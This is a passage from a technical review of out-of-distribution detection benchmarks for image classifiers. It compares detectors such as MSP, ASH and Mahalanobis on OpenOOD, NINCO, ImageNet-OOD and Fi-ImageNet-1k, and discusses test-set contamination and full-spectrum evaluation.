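On every benchmark except ImageNet-1K, Zhang and colleagues train each method three times and report the average and standard deviation. Some methods were very unstable. OpenGAN, which trains a second network to tell real features from generated ones, averaged a far-OOD AUROC of 54.6% on CIFAR-10 with a standard deviation of 15.5 points, compared with 0.1 for the nearest-neighbour detector. ImageNet-1K results come from a single classifier, usually a public one. On ImageNet-200, the near-OOD scores of most post-hoc detectors varied by less than 0.3 points between runs, though ReAct's varied by about one, so a half-point difference between methods on ImageNet-1K may not be meaningful.

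Version 1.5 also changed the positive class from ID to OOD images, so its FPR95 and AP figures are not comparable with those of version 1. The change does not affect AUROC, the main measure in both versions.

Version 1.5 came with an evaluator, a short program that downloads the test images, tunes the detector on the validation data and computes the scores. It also came with a public leaderboard, which researchers enter by filling in a form on the project's GitHub page. OpenOOD's test images are public, unlike those Fishyscapes kept private, so the ban on tuning with them depends on the entrants' honesty.

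### No detector wins everywhere

Three methods in the results below need a short introduction. ReAct caps unusually large values in the feature vector before the network computes its logits. ASH deletes a large share of the activations in a late layer and simplifies the rest. Both usually take their score from all the logits together, as the energy

$$S(x) = -\log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

which is low when any logit is large. Rotation prediction changes the training instead: the network also learns to tell how far an image has been rotated, and the detector uses both outputs. These are the AUROCs that Zhang and colleagues report, in percent:

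| Detector | CIFAR-10: near | CIFAR-10: far | ImageNet-1K: near | ImageNet-1K: far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Largest logit | 87.5 | 91.1 | 76.5 | 89.6 |
| ODIN | 82.9 | 88.0 | 74.8 | 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| ReAct | 87.1 | 90.4 | 77.4 | 93.7 |
| ASH | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 95.7 |
| Rotation prediction | 92.7 | 96.6 | 76.5 | 90.0 |

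ASH is the best of these on ImageNet-1K and the worst on CIFAR-10. The Mahalanobis detector scores only slightly above chance on near-OOD images for ImageNet-1K. Nearest neighbours has the best near-OOD score of any post-hoc detector on CIFAR-10 but is five points worse than MSP on ImageNet-1K.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the lack of a winner partly to inconsistent evaluation, since developers tuned their methods to different datasets. The network doesn't explain ASH's poor result on CIFAR-10, because ImageNet-200 also uses a ResNet-18 and ASH has the best far-OOD score of the post-hoc detectors there. Small images aren't the whole cause either, because ASH beats MSP on far-OOD images in the CIFAR-100 benchmark. ASH's far-OOD score is 12 points below MSP's with ten categories, but 3 points above it with 100, 4 with 200 and 10 with 1,000. The number of categories may well matter, although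 the test sets and image sizes also differ between these benchmarks.

Methods that change the training did best on CIFAR-10, where rotation prediction beat every post-hoc detector, but they lost that advantage on ImageNet-1K. The ImageNet-1K comparison is a little unfair, since Zhang and colleagues only fine-tuned an existing classifier for 30 epochs when a method had no official checkpoint. But on ImageNet-200 they trained every method from scratch, and the training methods that didn't use sample outliers still failed to beat MSP on near-OOD images.

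The methods also differ in speed. MSP, the largest logit and ReAct add almost nothing to the time a network needs to process an image. Zhang and colleagues list ASH, nearest neighbours and rotation prediction among the methods that can increase that time by orders of magnitude.

### Near-OOD: two points in six years

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed MSP in 2016. Later work clearly improved on it for far-OOD images on ImageNet-1K, where 14 of the 18 other post-hoc detectors with results have a higher AUROC, and ASH reaches 95.7% compared with 85.2% for MSP. On near-OOD images, only six of the 18 beat MSP, and the best of them, ASH, reaches 78.2% compared with 76.0% for MSP. Temperature scaling, which is also a step in ODIN, achieves half of that gain, with an AUROC of 77.1%.

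Among methods that don't train on outliers, only temperature scaling beat MSP on near-OOD images in the ImageNet-200 benchmark, with 83.7% against 83.3%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that progress on near-OOD detection is slow partly because developers had mostly designed and tested their methods on far-OOD data.

A larger improvement came from data augmentation, which means training a classifier on altered copies of its images. Nobody had designed these techniques for OOD detection. AugMix, for instance, blends each photograph with randomly distorted versions of itself to make the classifier more robust. With AugMix, ASH reached 82.2% on ImageNet-1K, the best near-OOD result in the study, and classification accuracy rose from 76.2% to 77.6%. The table gives near-OOD AUROC for all six techniques, in percent:

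| Training | ImageNet-1K: MSP | ImageNet-1K: ASH | ImageNet-200: MSP | ImageNet-200: ASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.0 | 78.2 | 83.3 | 82.4 |
| StyleAugment | 75.8 | 78.2 | 81.0 | 80.7 |
| RandAugment | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.2 | 81.6 |
| AugMix | 77.5 | 82.2 | 83.5 | 82.9 |
| DeepAugment | 76.7 | 79.1 | 81.4 | 80.6 |
| PixMix | 76.9 | 78.9 | 82.2 | 81.4 |
| RegMixup | 77.0 | 78.5 | 84.1 | 79.4 |

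Zhang and colleagues conclude that augmentation helps, and that it helps more when combined with a strong detector. They suggest, but did not test, that varied training images may make the network rely less on accidental cues, such as fine-grained patterns, that unknown objects can share with known ones.

The ImageNet-1K columns fit that conclusion, but the ImageNet-200 columns mostly don't. Five of the six techniques made ASH worse on ImageNet-200, and AugMix improved it by only half a point. The ImageNet-200 comparison is probably better controlled, because it uses three runs per technique under one training setup, while the ImageNet-1K classifiers were mostly checkpoints released by each technique's inventors. AugMix looks useful, but there is little evidence that augmentation helps in general.

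### A different classifier reorders the detectors

Zhang and colleagues also ran several post-hoc detectors on two vision transformers, networks that split an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. Both classify ImageNet-1K with about 81% accuracy, against 76% for ResNet-50. More accurate classifiers often support better OOD detection, so the researchers expected the transformers to improve it, but they found no clear gain. ASH and ReAct, the two best detectors on ResNet-50, did much worse on the transformers. The relative Mahalanobis detector did far better on them than on ResNet-50. It takes an image's distance to the closest category and subtracts its distance to the training data as a whole, so being unusual in general counts for less.

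A larger test from 2026 shows the same sensitivity. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, ran 21 detectors on eight classifiers. Their new test set consists of 655 photographs from ImageNet's own validation set that had the wrong label and show none of the 1,000 categories. These are some of the AUROCs on it, in percent:

| Detector | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt-B | SwinV2-B | ViT-B/16 |
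|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 71.8 | 73.7 | 71.7 | 75.5 |
| ReAct | 54.5 | 72.8 | 70.7 | 76.2 |
| ASH | 70.4 | 55.7 | 62.3 | 56.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 61.5 | 76.4 | 74.1 | 81.4 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 73.0 | 79.0 | 76.0 | 81.2 |

The plain Mahalanobis detector is one of the worst of these methods on ResNet50 but the best on ViT-B/16. ASH does well on ResNet50 and poorly on ViT-B/16. It also fails on ConvNeXt-B, which is a convolutional network like ResNet50, so the transformer architecture can't be the only cause. Training may matter as much as design, since the three newer networks were trained on ImageNet-21K before ImageNet-1K and ResNet50 was not. ReAct's poor result on ResNet50 is another reason not to generalize from one test, because it came second on OpenOOD's ResNet-50. The two tests use different images, and their classifiers may also have been trained differently.

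The choice of classifier can also matter much more than the choice of detector. Using the best of the 21 detectors for each test set, Rozumnyi and colleagues get an AUROC of 86.5% on NINCO with ResNet50 and 96.7% with EVA02-L, a large transformer. On SSB-hard the figures are 78.3% and 92.7%. These figures are optimistic, because picking the best detector requires the test labels, but the differences between the classifiers are much larger than ASH's two points. However, EVA02-L had trained on the labels of ImageNet-21K, the source of SSB-hard's categories, so it had probably learned to name many of the objects that the benchmark counts as unknown.

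### What is unknown to a model trained on the web?

Models trained on huge web collections make this problem much larger. OpenOOD v1.5 was an early test of two of them, CLIP and DINOv2. Zhang and colleagues used CLIP without further training, comparing each image with the names of the 1,000 ImageNet categories. DINOv2 has no link to text, so they trained one linear layer on its fixed features. They compared both models with a transformer of the same size trained on ImageNet-1K labels, and used MSP and the largest logit as detectors.

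DINOv2 beat the ordinary classifier on both near-OOD and far-OOD images. CLIP was much better on far-OOD images, but its near-OOD results were mixed. Zhang and colleagues thought it too early to judge CLIP, since most detectors didn't work with it and the only one made for it was equivalent to MSP.

They also offer a formal definition of OOD data, which helps to show where the difficulty lies. A distribution is OOD relative to a reference distribution if, for every $\delta$ between 0 and 1, there is a region $R$ of inputs and labels with

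$$\int_R p_{\text{OOD}}(x,y)\,dx\,dy > \delta \quad\text{and}\quad \int_R p_{\text{ID}}(x,y)\,dx\,dy < \epsilon \ \text{ for all } \epsilon > 0$$

In words, practically all of the OOD data lies where the reference distribution has nothing.

The definition works only with a fixed reference distribution. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K, the training data is the obvious choice. For CLIP, the reference could be the web data it was trained on, in which case most of NINCO is probably in-distribution, or ImageNet-1K, in which case NINCO is OOD regardless of CLIP's training data. OpenOOD in effect uses ImageNet-1K, and Miyai and colleagues later made the same choice explicit by defining OOD relative to the categories that the user names.

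Experiments with negative labels show what this does to the task. The NegLabel detector gives CLIP the names of the known categories plus a long list of other words. If $a(x,t)$ measures how well image $x$ matches text $t$, the score is the share of the match that goes to known names:

$$s(x)=\frac{\sum_{c\,\in\,\text{known}} a(x,c)}{\sum_{c\,\in\,\text{known}} a(x,c)+\sum_{m\,\in\,\text{other}} a(x,m)}$$

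A low share marks the image as OOD. One photograph that Rozumnyi and colleagues collected shows a Denison barb, a small fish labeled "electric ray" in ImageNet. Most of the match should go to "Denison barb" if the list of other words contains it, but "electric ray" may be the best match available if the list has nothing like a barb.

Rozumnyi and colleagues tried this with eight CLIP-type models. Using words from a general dictionary, the models wrongly accepted 45% of NINCO's images on average, at a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. Adding a language model's suggestions of close relatives for each ImageNet category cut that to 41%. When the list contained the true names of NINCO's categories, the share fell to 5%. No real system could have that last list, but the result shows that the models could already tell nearly all of the "unknown" objects from the known ones if they had the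 right words.

For a CLIP-type model, then, NINCO mainly tests whether a list of class names is complete. An incomplete list is a problem for anyone who uses such a model as a classifier, and Miyai's definition suits that problem. But the original safety concern was whether a model could detect something it never encountered in training, and a benchmark of ordinary web photographs is a poor test of that for a model trained on the web. Ranking CLIP with a ResNet-50 also compares models whose training covered the test objects to very different degrees.

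### Near and far, by content or by difficulty

OpenOOD has used several definitions of near and far. In version 1, near-OOD sets differed from the ID data only in their categories, while far-OOD sets also differed in style. Version 1.5 groups the CIFAR test sets by content, counting pictures of objects as near, and digits, textures and scenes as far. Zhang and colleagues found grouping by content impractical for ImageNet, because almost anything resembles one of its 1,000 varied categories. So they measured how well detectors did on each test set and called the hard ones near.

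This makes it circular to say that near-OOD detection is harder on ImageNet. The CIFAR groups are sorted by content, so they allow a proper check, and on CIFAR-100 near-OOD detection is often not harder. Nine of the 20 post-hoc detectors have a lower AUROC on the far-OOD group than on the near-OOD group. MSP, for example, gets 80.3% on near-OOD and 77.8% on far-OOD.

Sorting by measured difficulty has a weakness too, because the order depends on the classifier. Rozumnyi and colleagues used the best detector for each set and found that Textures, a far-OOD set, was harder than NINCO for six of their eight classifiers. EVA02-L, for example, had an AUROC of 94.1% on Textures and 96.7% on NINCO. Part of the reason is that some Textures images contain ImageNet objects. On a small hand-cleaned sample of Textures, EVA02-L reached 98.3%, which restores the original order.

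The grouping of datasets into near-OOD and far-OOD can change the conclusions. Version 1 had put iNaturalist and OpenImage-O in ImageNet's near-OOD group, and version 1.5 moved both to far-OOD. In version 1, nearest neighbours had the best near-OOD score on ImageNet, 80.8%, and MSP was more than 11 points behind. In version 1.5, nearest neighbours scores 71.1% and MSP is five points ahead. A reader of the first paper would have picked nearest neighbours for near-OOD detection, which the second paper advises against. Some of the reversal may come from corrected code, and some from dropping ImageNet-O, which put MSP at a disadvantage because its images were selected for being misclassified by a ResNet-50 with high confidence.

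Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv proposed an alternative in 2023. For each combination of classifier and detector, they sort the images of ImageNet-21K into levels of difficulty by the detector's scores and report AUROC at every level. Zhang and colleagues object that this takes a lot of computing and gives each detector a different set of images at each level, so the results are hard to compare. The objection is fair for a leaderboard, but fixed groups are still easy to misread. The scores for single test sets, which OpenOOD also publishes, are safer to rely on than the two averages.

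### The leaderboard in 2026

Zhang and colleagues planned a version 2 that would add object detection, segmentation and text. They had run one small trial outside classification, using a network that estimates a person's age from a photograph of their face. They tested three detectors (MSP, the largest logit and energy) with textures and scenes as the OOD images. None beat chance on both sets. Energy, for instance, scored 63.7% on scenes but 45.3% on textures. They saw the trial as strong evidence that the framework applies to other tasks, but it shows only that the code runs on them, not that the detectors work.

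Version 2 had not appeared by June 2026. GitPedia's *OpenOOD*, a copy of the project's code page from that month, lists version 1.5 as the latest release, and the call for help with version 2 remains only as hidden text. The library has grown to more than 60 methods. The leaderboard's front page, OpenOOD's *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), still refers to 40 methods and six tables, and its only news item is the June 2023 launch announcement.

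New papers still use the OpenOOD protocol, which has held up better than the website. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (June 2026) reports results on the same four ID datasets. *AOE* (2026) also follows version 1.5, and its MSP results on CIFAR-10 match those of Zhang and colleagues, including the standard deviations. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) reports baseline averages for far-OOD images that also match theirs. Readers can therefore compare new methods across papers, which was impossible in 2021. However, a mistake in OpenOOD's baselines would spread to every paper that reuses them.

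Papers can follow the protocol and still differ in important ways. *AOE* describes the far-OOD group as the one with stronger covariate shift. That was version 1's definition, but version 1.5 chose the ImageNet groups differently. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) applies the near and far groups to CLIP and reports an AUROC of 84.2% on NINCO and 96.7% on Textures. It reports 100.00% with CIFAR-10 as ID and MNIST digits as OOD, so that pair is no longer useful for comparing good methods.

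Some researchers have concluded that the field needs harder tests. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection*, from January 2025, calls the conventional benchmarks saturated and proposes ImageNet-X, which has more difficult semantic shifts. The criticism is largely justified for far-OOD images. For near-OOD images, whether it is justified depends on the classifier. With a ResNet-50, the best result in OpenOOD's study was 82.2%, so there is still plenty of room for improvement.

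## 2023 to 2026: known objects in the test sets of unknown ones

Part of the remaining gap on near-OOD images can't be closed, because many images that benchmarks count as unknown show one of the classifier's own categories. The CIFAR tests already had this fault, since Tiny ImageNet, used as a source of unknown images, contains dogs, which are also a CIFAR-10 category. The fault is harder to avoid with ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 varied categories.

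### What contamination does to a score

Suppose 100 of a benchmark's 1,000 "unknown" images actually show known categories. An ideal detector, which judges only whether a known category is present, flags the other 900 and accepts these 100. The benchmark counts the 100 as misses, so the detector has caught only 90% of the OOD images. FPR95 is measured where it catches 95%, so the threshold has to drop until the detector also flags 50 of the mislabelled images. The detector scores these images like ordinary ID images, so it also flags about half of all ID images, which gives it an FPR95 of about 50%.

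The ID-positive version of FPR95 is less affected. A threshold that accepts 95% of ID images also accepts about 95 of the 100 mislabelled images, so FPR95 is 9.5% instead of zero. AUROC falls from 100% to about 95%.

Contamination can also favour the weaker of two models. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) shows a photograph of a flying fox, an unknown class, with oranges in the background. Orange is an ImageNet class. A vision transformer recognised the oranges and accepted the image, which counted as an error. A ResNet-50 misclassified the image as a squirrel monkey, but with low confidence, which counted as a correct rejection.

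### Places, Species and nine other test sets

Bitterwolf and his co-authors looked for ImageNet categories in 400 random images from each of the common test sets, leaving unclear images out of the count. They found two kinds of contamination. Sometimes a whole category overlaps, as "hayfield" in Places does with ImageNet's "hay". In other cases a known object appears by accident, such as an airplane in a picture labelled "sky" or a zebra in the "striped" category of Textures. Comparing category names can't catch the accidental cases.

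The table gives the share of contaminated images in each set and the FPR95 that an ideal detector would get, which is 95% of that share. The last two columns come from Rozumnyi and colleagues, who tested the EVA02-L transformer on the full sets and on the images kept after the 2023 inspection, using the best of 21 detectors each time. Here and in the rest of this section, FPR95 treats ID as the positive class, so it is the share of OOD images accepted as ID. All figures are in percent.

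| Test set | Contaminated | Ideal detector | EVA02-L, full set | EVA02-L, cleaned sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5 | 56.5 | 25.3 | 9.2 |
| Species | 57.0 | 54.2 | 40.2 | 15.1 |
| SSB-easy | 53.4 | 50.7 | 30.0 | 7.3 |
| SSB-hard | 41.6 | 39.5 | 33.1 | 24.0 |
| COOD | 38.2 | 36.3 | 13.8 | 9.0 |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 32.1 | 30.5 | 48.2 | 35.7 |
| 360OpenSetClasses | 26.9 | 25.6 | 11.9 | 7.2 |
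| Textures | 25.6 | 24.3 | 21.2 | 9.7 |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2 | 19.2 | 18.0 | 12.3 |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9 | 4.7 | 5.8 | 4.3 |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.5 |

With samples of 400, the larger shares are uncertain by about five points either way, which doesn't change the conclusion. Cleaning improved EVA02-L's score on every set, and its average FPR95 fell from 22.6% to 12.2%.

On Places, EVA02-L accepts 25% of the images, while an ideal detector that recognised known objects as reliably there as on ImageNet would accept at least 56%. EVA02-L scores this well only by rejecting many images that show known categories, so contaminated test sets reward such rejections as well as penalising correct answers. Some of the known objects are small or in the background. EVA02-L also learned finer categories from ImageNet-21K, so it may treat a rainbow lorikeet as something other than the "lorikeet"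 of ImageNet-1K.

SSB-hard matters most for current rankings because it is one of the two near-OOD sets that OpenOOD uses for ImageNet. With 41.6% contamination, an ideal detector would have an AUROC of about 79% on it. A perfect score on the other set, NINCO, would bring the average to about 90%. The best near-OOD result in OpenOOD's study, 82.2%, is therefore about 8 points below the achievable maximum rather than 18.

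Contamination also hides differences between detectors. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from their sample of Species, the FPR95 of a vision transformer fell by 25.6 points with MSP and by 33.2 with the Mahalanobis distance. More than 85% of the Species images that one strong detector had supposedly missed contained known objects. *COSTARR* (2025), a paper on open-set recognition, found known objects in Places by examining the images on which two methods differed. Its main results exclude test sets with more than 20% contamination.

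### NINCO: 5,879 images checked by hand

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein concluded that building a clean and difficult test set requires looking at every image, because an automatic filter good enough for the job would already have solved the problem the test set is meant to pose. They built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") by inspecting all the images themselves instead of hiring annotators.

They started from 64 categories that they judged to be outside ImageNet-1K. Of these, 35 came from Species, and the rest came from collections of food, household objects and scenes, or from the web. Because 1,000 categories are too many to remember, they displayed a classifier's top five predictions beside each picture. They removed an image if any part of a known object was visible, if they were unsure, or if the unknown object wasn't visible, as in photographs of animal tracks.

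Under their strict definition, an object is unknown only if it fits none of the names ImageNet lists for its categories. The orangutan category lists several names, including the scientific name of the Bornean species. A Sumatran orangutan doesn't fit that scientific name, but it does fit "orangutan", so it can't count as unknown. The northern elephant seal can count as unknown because it has no external ears and so is not a sea lion.

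Detectors rank differently on NINCO than on the older sets. For a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the best detector on the older sets was ViM, which combines the logits with a measure of how far an image's features lie from the main directions of variation in the training features. On NINCO, Mahalanobis came first, and relative Mahalanobis rose from sixth place to second. With MSP as the detector, the best classifier also changed. These differences could be due to NINCO's different objects as well as to contamination in the older sets, but the paper reports broadly similar conclusions on the cleaned samples of those sets.

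NINCO's categories also show where a detector fails. The best pairing, the pretrained transformer with Mahalanobis, accepted 27.5% of images on average over the 64 categories. It accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which it tended to confuse with sea lions, and 84% of the donuts, which it confused with bagels. The fur seals can be recognized, since a transformer trained on the categories of ImageNet-21K, which include "fur seal", classified 92% of them correctly.

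### Blank images that many detectors accept

NINCO comes with 17 "unit tests", sets of simple artificial images that any detector should reject. Bitterwolf and his co-authors count a test as failed if a detector accepts more than 10% of the test's 400 images. They report the number of failures separately because an average over many test sets would hide them.

Some of the best detectors for natural photographs did badly. On ConvNeXt networks, with or without pretraining on ImageNet-21K, Mahalanobis and ViM accepted every plain black, white and grey image, while MSP rejected them all. This matters in practice because a covered or broken camera may well produce a black image. The failures also depend on the classifier, as Mahalanobis rejected all the plain images when used with the pretrained vision transformer. Mahalanobis, relative Mahalanobis and ViM each failed several tests on at least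 21 of the 26 classifiers.

### ImageNet-OOD: unknown objects, same kind of photograph

NINCO's photographs mostly come from different sources than ImageNet's, so a detector might react to a difference in photographic style. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) tried to rule this out in *ImageNet-OOD* by taking their unknown images from ImageNet-21K, which was collected in the same way as ImageNet-1K.

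They removed the 1,000 known categories and everything above or below them in WordNet, the hierarchy of word meanings that ImageNet is based on. "Frozen dessert" was removed, for example, because it includes ice cream, a known category. They also removed all living things, because WordNet is unreliable for them. Pictures of "herbivore" show cattle, but the hierarchy doesn't connect the two. Finally, they removed categories that a classifier might reasonably treat as versions of known ones. A classifier that has only seen dogs and vehicles may have learned to separate "animal" from "vehicle", in which case a cat is arguably a covariate shift.

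The last step was 20 hours of choosing categories by eye, to avoid pairs like viola and violin, followed by a six-hour review to remove mislabelled images. The finished set has 31,807 images in 637 categories. The review averaged less than a second per image, so it can't have been as thorough as NINCO's. The set also doesn't test detection of unknown animals or plants.

The table shows AUROCs in percent, averaged over 13 convolutional networks. In the first two columns, the ID images are ordinary ImageNet photographs. In the last column, they are sketches of known categories, which a detector of new categories should accept.

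| Detector | Photographs against OpenImage-O | Photographs against ImageNet-OOD | Sketches against ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6 | 79.8 | 46.4 |
| Largest logit | 87.9 | 80.5 | 41.0 |
| Largest cosine similarity | 85.8 | 80.7 | 38.0 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 | 31.8 |
| ASH | 90.1 | 79.5 | 41.8 |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0 | 64.8 | 30.7 |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.0 | 59.3 | 26.3 |

ASH beats MSP by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O but is slightly behind it on ImageNet-OOD, where no detector beats MSP by even one point. Contamination can't explain the difference, because OpenImage-O has little of it. In the last column every detector is below 50%, so it usually rates a sketch of a known object as more anomalous than a photograph of an unknown one. The newer detectors make this mistake more often than MSP.

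A sketch is a drastic change, so this comparison alone might only show that large shifts are easier to detect than small ones. Yang and colleagues therefore compared ImageNet-OOD with ImageNet-R, a set of artistic and other renditions of known categories, and grouped the images by their distance from the closest ImageNet photograph in the features of a separate network. At equal distances, ViM, ReAct and the energy score still responded more strongly to the renditions than to the unknown objects. This is better evidence that they respond more to covariate than to semantic shift, though it depends on distances measured with a single network.

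They also ran detectors on untrained networks with random weights, which should score 50%. The detectors scored close to that on ImageNet-OOD, but above it on blurred ImageNet photographs and below it on noisy ones, so the pixels alone could shift the scores.

The largest logit beats MSP by 0.7 points on ImageNet-OOD, although both rank the unknown images almost identically. The gain comes from known images that the classifier labels wrongly, which MSP tends to flag and the largest logit tends to accept. When Yang and colleagues counted misclassified images as ones to reject, MSP led by 2.8 points, so the largest logit is worse for anyone who wants a warning before the classifier makes a mistake.

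These findings may not extend to classifiers with broader pretraining, since all 13 networks were trained on ImageNet-1K alone. With the pretrained transformer on NINCO, Mahalanobis accepted 27.5% of images, compared with 51.9% for MSP. ImageNet-21K contains many of NINCO's categories, but Bitterwolf and colleagues found that pretraining gave no substantially greater advantage on those categories.

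*ICONIC-444* (2026), which introduces a dataset of 3.1 million images for OOD research, names NINCO and ImageNet-OOD as the remedies for contamination in ImageNet tests. Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, test on both but still use the older ImageNet-O as well. They describe all three as having no categories in common with the ID data, although about a fifth of ImageNet-O shows ImageNet categories.

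### Fi-ImageNet-1k: unknown objects among the known ones

ImageNet-O illustrates the risk of selecting images that a classifier confidently gets wrong, since the classifier may be confident because the known category really is in the image. Ordinary classification has a similar problem. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that at least 36% of the images in ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of images that models had got wrong, have the wrong label.

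Rozumnyi and his co-authors used mislabelled photographs from ImageNet as test images in Fi-ImageNet-1k, so these images went through the same collection process as the ID data. The team started from *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), which relabelled all 50,000 images of the ImageNet-1K validation set. It left 2,597 images without a category, marking 474 as showing no ImageNet category and the others as uncertain.

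Two annotators judged each of these images separately. They had a description by the language model GPT-5.4, the results of a reverse image search, the original label and two lists of similar ImageNet categories to compare. If they disagreed, a third annotator joined them. An image needed unanimous agreement to be included, and the annotators also had to name what it showed. Of the images, 655 qualified as OOD, 962 showed an ImageNet category, and 980 remained ambiguous.

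Even a careful relabelling did not reliably identify unknown objects. Of the 474 images it had marked as outside ImageNet, the annotators confirmed 205 and found a known category in 197.

The resulting set is much harder than earlier ones. With EVA02-L and the best of the 21 detectors for each set, FPR95 is 65.0%, against 16.9% on NINCO and 18.8% on ImageNet-OOD. The best of the eight classifiers reached 64.4%. CLIP-type models did better with negative labels suggested by a language model, but the best still accepted 51% of the images.

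A set of 655 images is large enough to support the main comparison. If a detector accepts a share $p$ of $n$ images, the standard error of that share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which for 65% of 655 images is 1.9 points. The 95% margin is just under four points, while the gap to NINCO is 48. Rozumnyi and colleagues also drew 1,000 random subsets of 655 images from each of the older sets, and the average over the subsets stayed within 0.13 points of the full result.

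On EVA02-L, Mahalanobis has an FPR95 of 66.7%, relative Mahalanobis 66.4% and the best detector 65.0%. These gaps are too small to rank the three with any confidence, especially because the best detector was chosen using the test images. The set also has little more than one image for each of its 522 categories, so unlike NINCO, it can't show which kinds of object a detector misses.

The margin of error doesn't account for how the images were selected, either. The people who checked ImageNet's labels had already mistaken each one for the labelled category, and 55% show a close relative of that category, such as another breed or a similar instrument. The set is therefore a good test of the hardest cases, but it doesn't estimate how often a deployed detector would fail. ImageNet's training images went through a similar process and probably contain similar mistakes. If some training images labelled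 "electric ray" show other fish, a classifier that accepts such a fish is applying what it learned from them.

### A test for trained categories labelled as unknown

A benchmark can also be contaminated when the model has trained on its "unknown" category. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a case involving scanned documents. With memos as the unknown category, the detector had an AUROC of 32.6%, much worse than guessing. The model had trained on memos, and the ID examples used to fit the detector included them, so the detector rated memos as more normal than other known documents. After the model was retrained without memos, the same detector reached 91.1%.

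Balachandran turned this into a test that needs no retraining. It compares a supervised probe, like those used on the materials networks, with the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour detectors, which don't see the OOD labels. A leak is likely if the probe has an AUROC of at least 95% but neither detector reaches 65%. The reasoning is that a network learns to separate its training categories almost perfectly, whereas a new category that is hard to detect is usually hard for the probe too. For one category that was in fact new, newsgroup posts about Mac hardware, the detectors were near chance and the probe reached only 88%.

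To validate the test, Balachandran deliberately built 20 leaked comparisons and 32 clean ones, using four networks trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The test caught 18 of the leaks, and both it missed involved CIFAR-10's cats. Twenty of the clean comparisons matched leaked ones except that the category was removed from the data used to fit the detector, and the test cleared all 20. It raised one false alarm, on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, a clean pair that is very hard for one of the networks.

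The audit then covered 24 standard pairings of these four networks with OOD datasets. The test flagged only the CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 pair that had already caused the false alarm. Balachandran concluded that the standard method of pairing separate datasets does not introduce this kind of leak. This is plausible because the test dataset is not used in training or in fitting the detector.

The evidence is still narrow. The 52 validation cases share four networks, and none of the audited pairs uses ImageNet as the ID dataset. The recommended form of the test flagged the original memo leak in only two of five runs.

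A dataset can also pass the test and still contain known objects. The test did not flag STL-10, one of the audited datasets, although it shares nine of its ten categories with CIFAR-10. An ideal detector would have an AUROC of only about 55% on that pair, since nearly all the "unknown" images belong to known categories. The better of the two detectors scored 80% on one network and 77% on the other, so the detectors must have been rejecting many known objects because the pictures looked different from those in CIFAR-10.

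## 2022 to 2026: known objects under changed conditions

Removing known objects from the OOD images leaves open whether a detector should flag a known object that looks unusual, such as a blurred photograph or a drawing of a dog when dogs are a known category. The detectors in the STL-10 example rejected pictures of familiar categories because the pictures didn't look like those in CIFAR-10, and researchers disagree about whether that is a mistake.

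In *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), Yang, Zhou and Liu observed that researchers agreed on how to treat new categories but not covariate shift. Papers either left altered images of known objects out of the test or counted them as OOD. Yang and his co-authors objected that counting them as OOD contradicts a basic goal of machine learning, which is to cope with data beyond the training set. They proposed full-spectrum detection, in which the detector should accept such images, for example a drawing of a dog when dogs are a known category.

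The older, opposite view is that every shifted image counts as OOD. In their paper on ImageNet-OOD, Yang and colleagues trace this view to the evaluation of Generalized ODIN, a detector from 2020. In failure detection, the detector should flag the drawing only if the classifier gets it wrong.

| Input | Full-spectrum detection | Detection of any shift | Failure detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn dog, labelled "dog" | Accept | Flag | Accept |
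| Drawn dog, labelled "cat" | Accept | Flag | Flag |
| Ordinary photograph of a dog, labelled "cat" | Accept | Accept | Flag |
| Car, given to a classifier of animals | Flag | Flag | Flag |

All three agree only on the car, so a detector that is perfect by one standard makes errors by the other two.

### Altered pictures on the known side

OpenOOD's full-spectrum test uses the same OOD images as its standard ImageNet test but adds three sets of images to the ID side. ImageNet-C contains photographs with 15 kinds of distortion, such as noise, blur and weather effects, at five levels of severity. OpenOOD draws 10,000 images evenly from the 75 combinations. ImageNet-R has 30,000 paintings, cartoons and other renditions of 200 ImageNet categories. ImageNet-V2 has 10,000 ordinary photographs, collected later to test whether a classifier depends on quirks of the original ImageNet photographs.

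Zhang and colleagues found that the near-OOD AUROC of most detectors fell by more than ten points. The table shows some results for ImageNet-1K with a ResNet-50, in percent. The standard figures and both MOS figures come from Zhang and colleagues. The other full-spectrum figures are averages calculated from the SSB-hard and NINCO results in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026).

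| Detector | Standard | Full-spectrum | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.0 | 60.8 | 15.2 |
| Largest logit | 76.5 | 57.5 | 19.0 |
| ReAct | 77.4 | 59.9 | 17.5 |
| ASH | 78.2 | 60.5 | 17.7 |
| Nearest neighbours | 71.1 | 51.8 | 19.3 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 77.0 | 62.1 | 14.9 |
| GradNorm | 73.0 | 62.7 | 10.3 |
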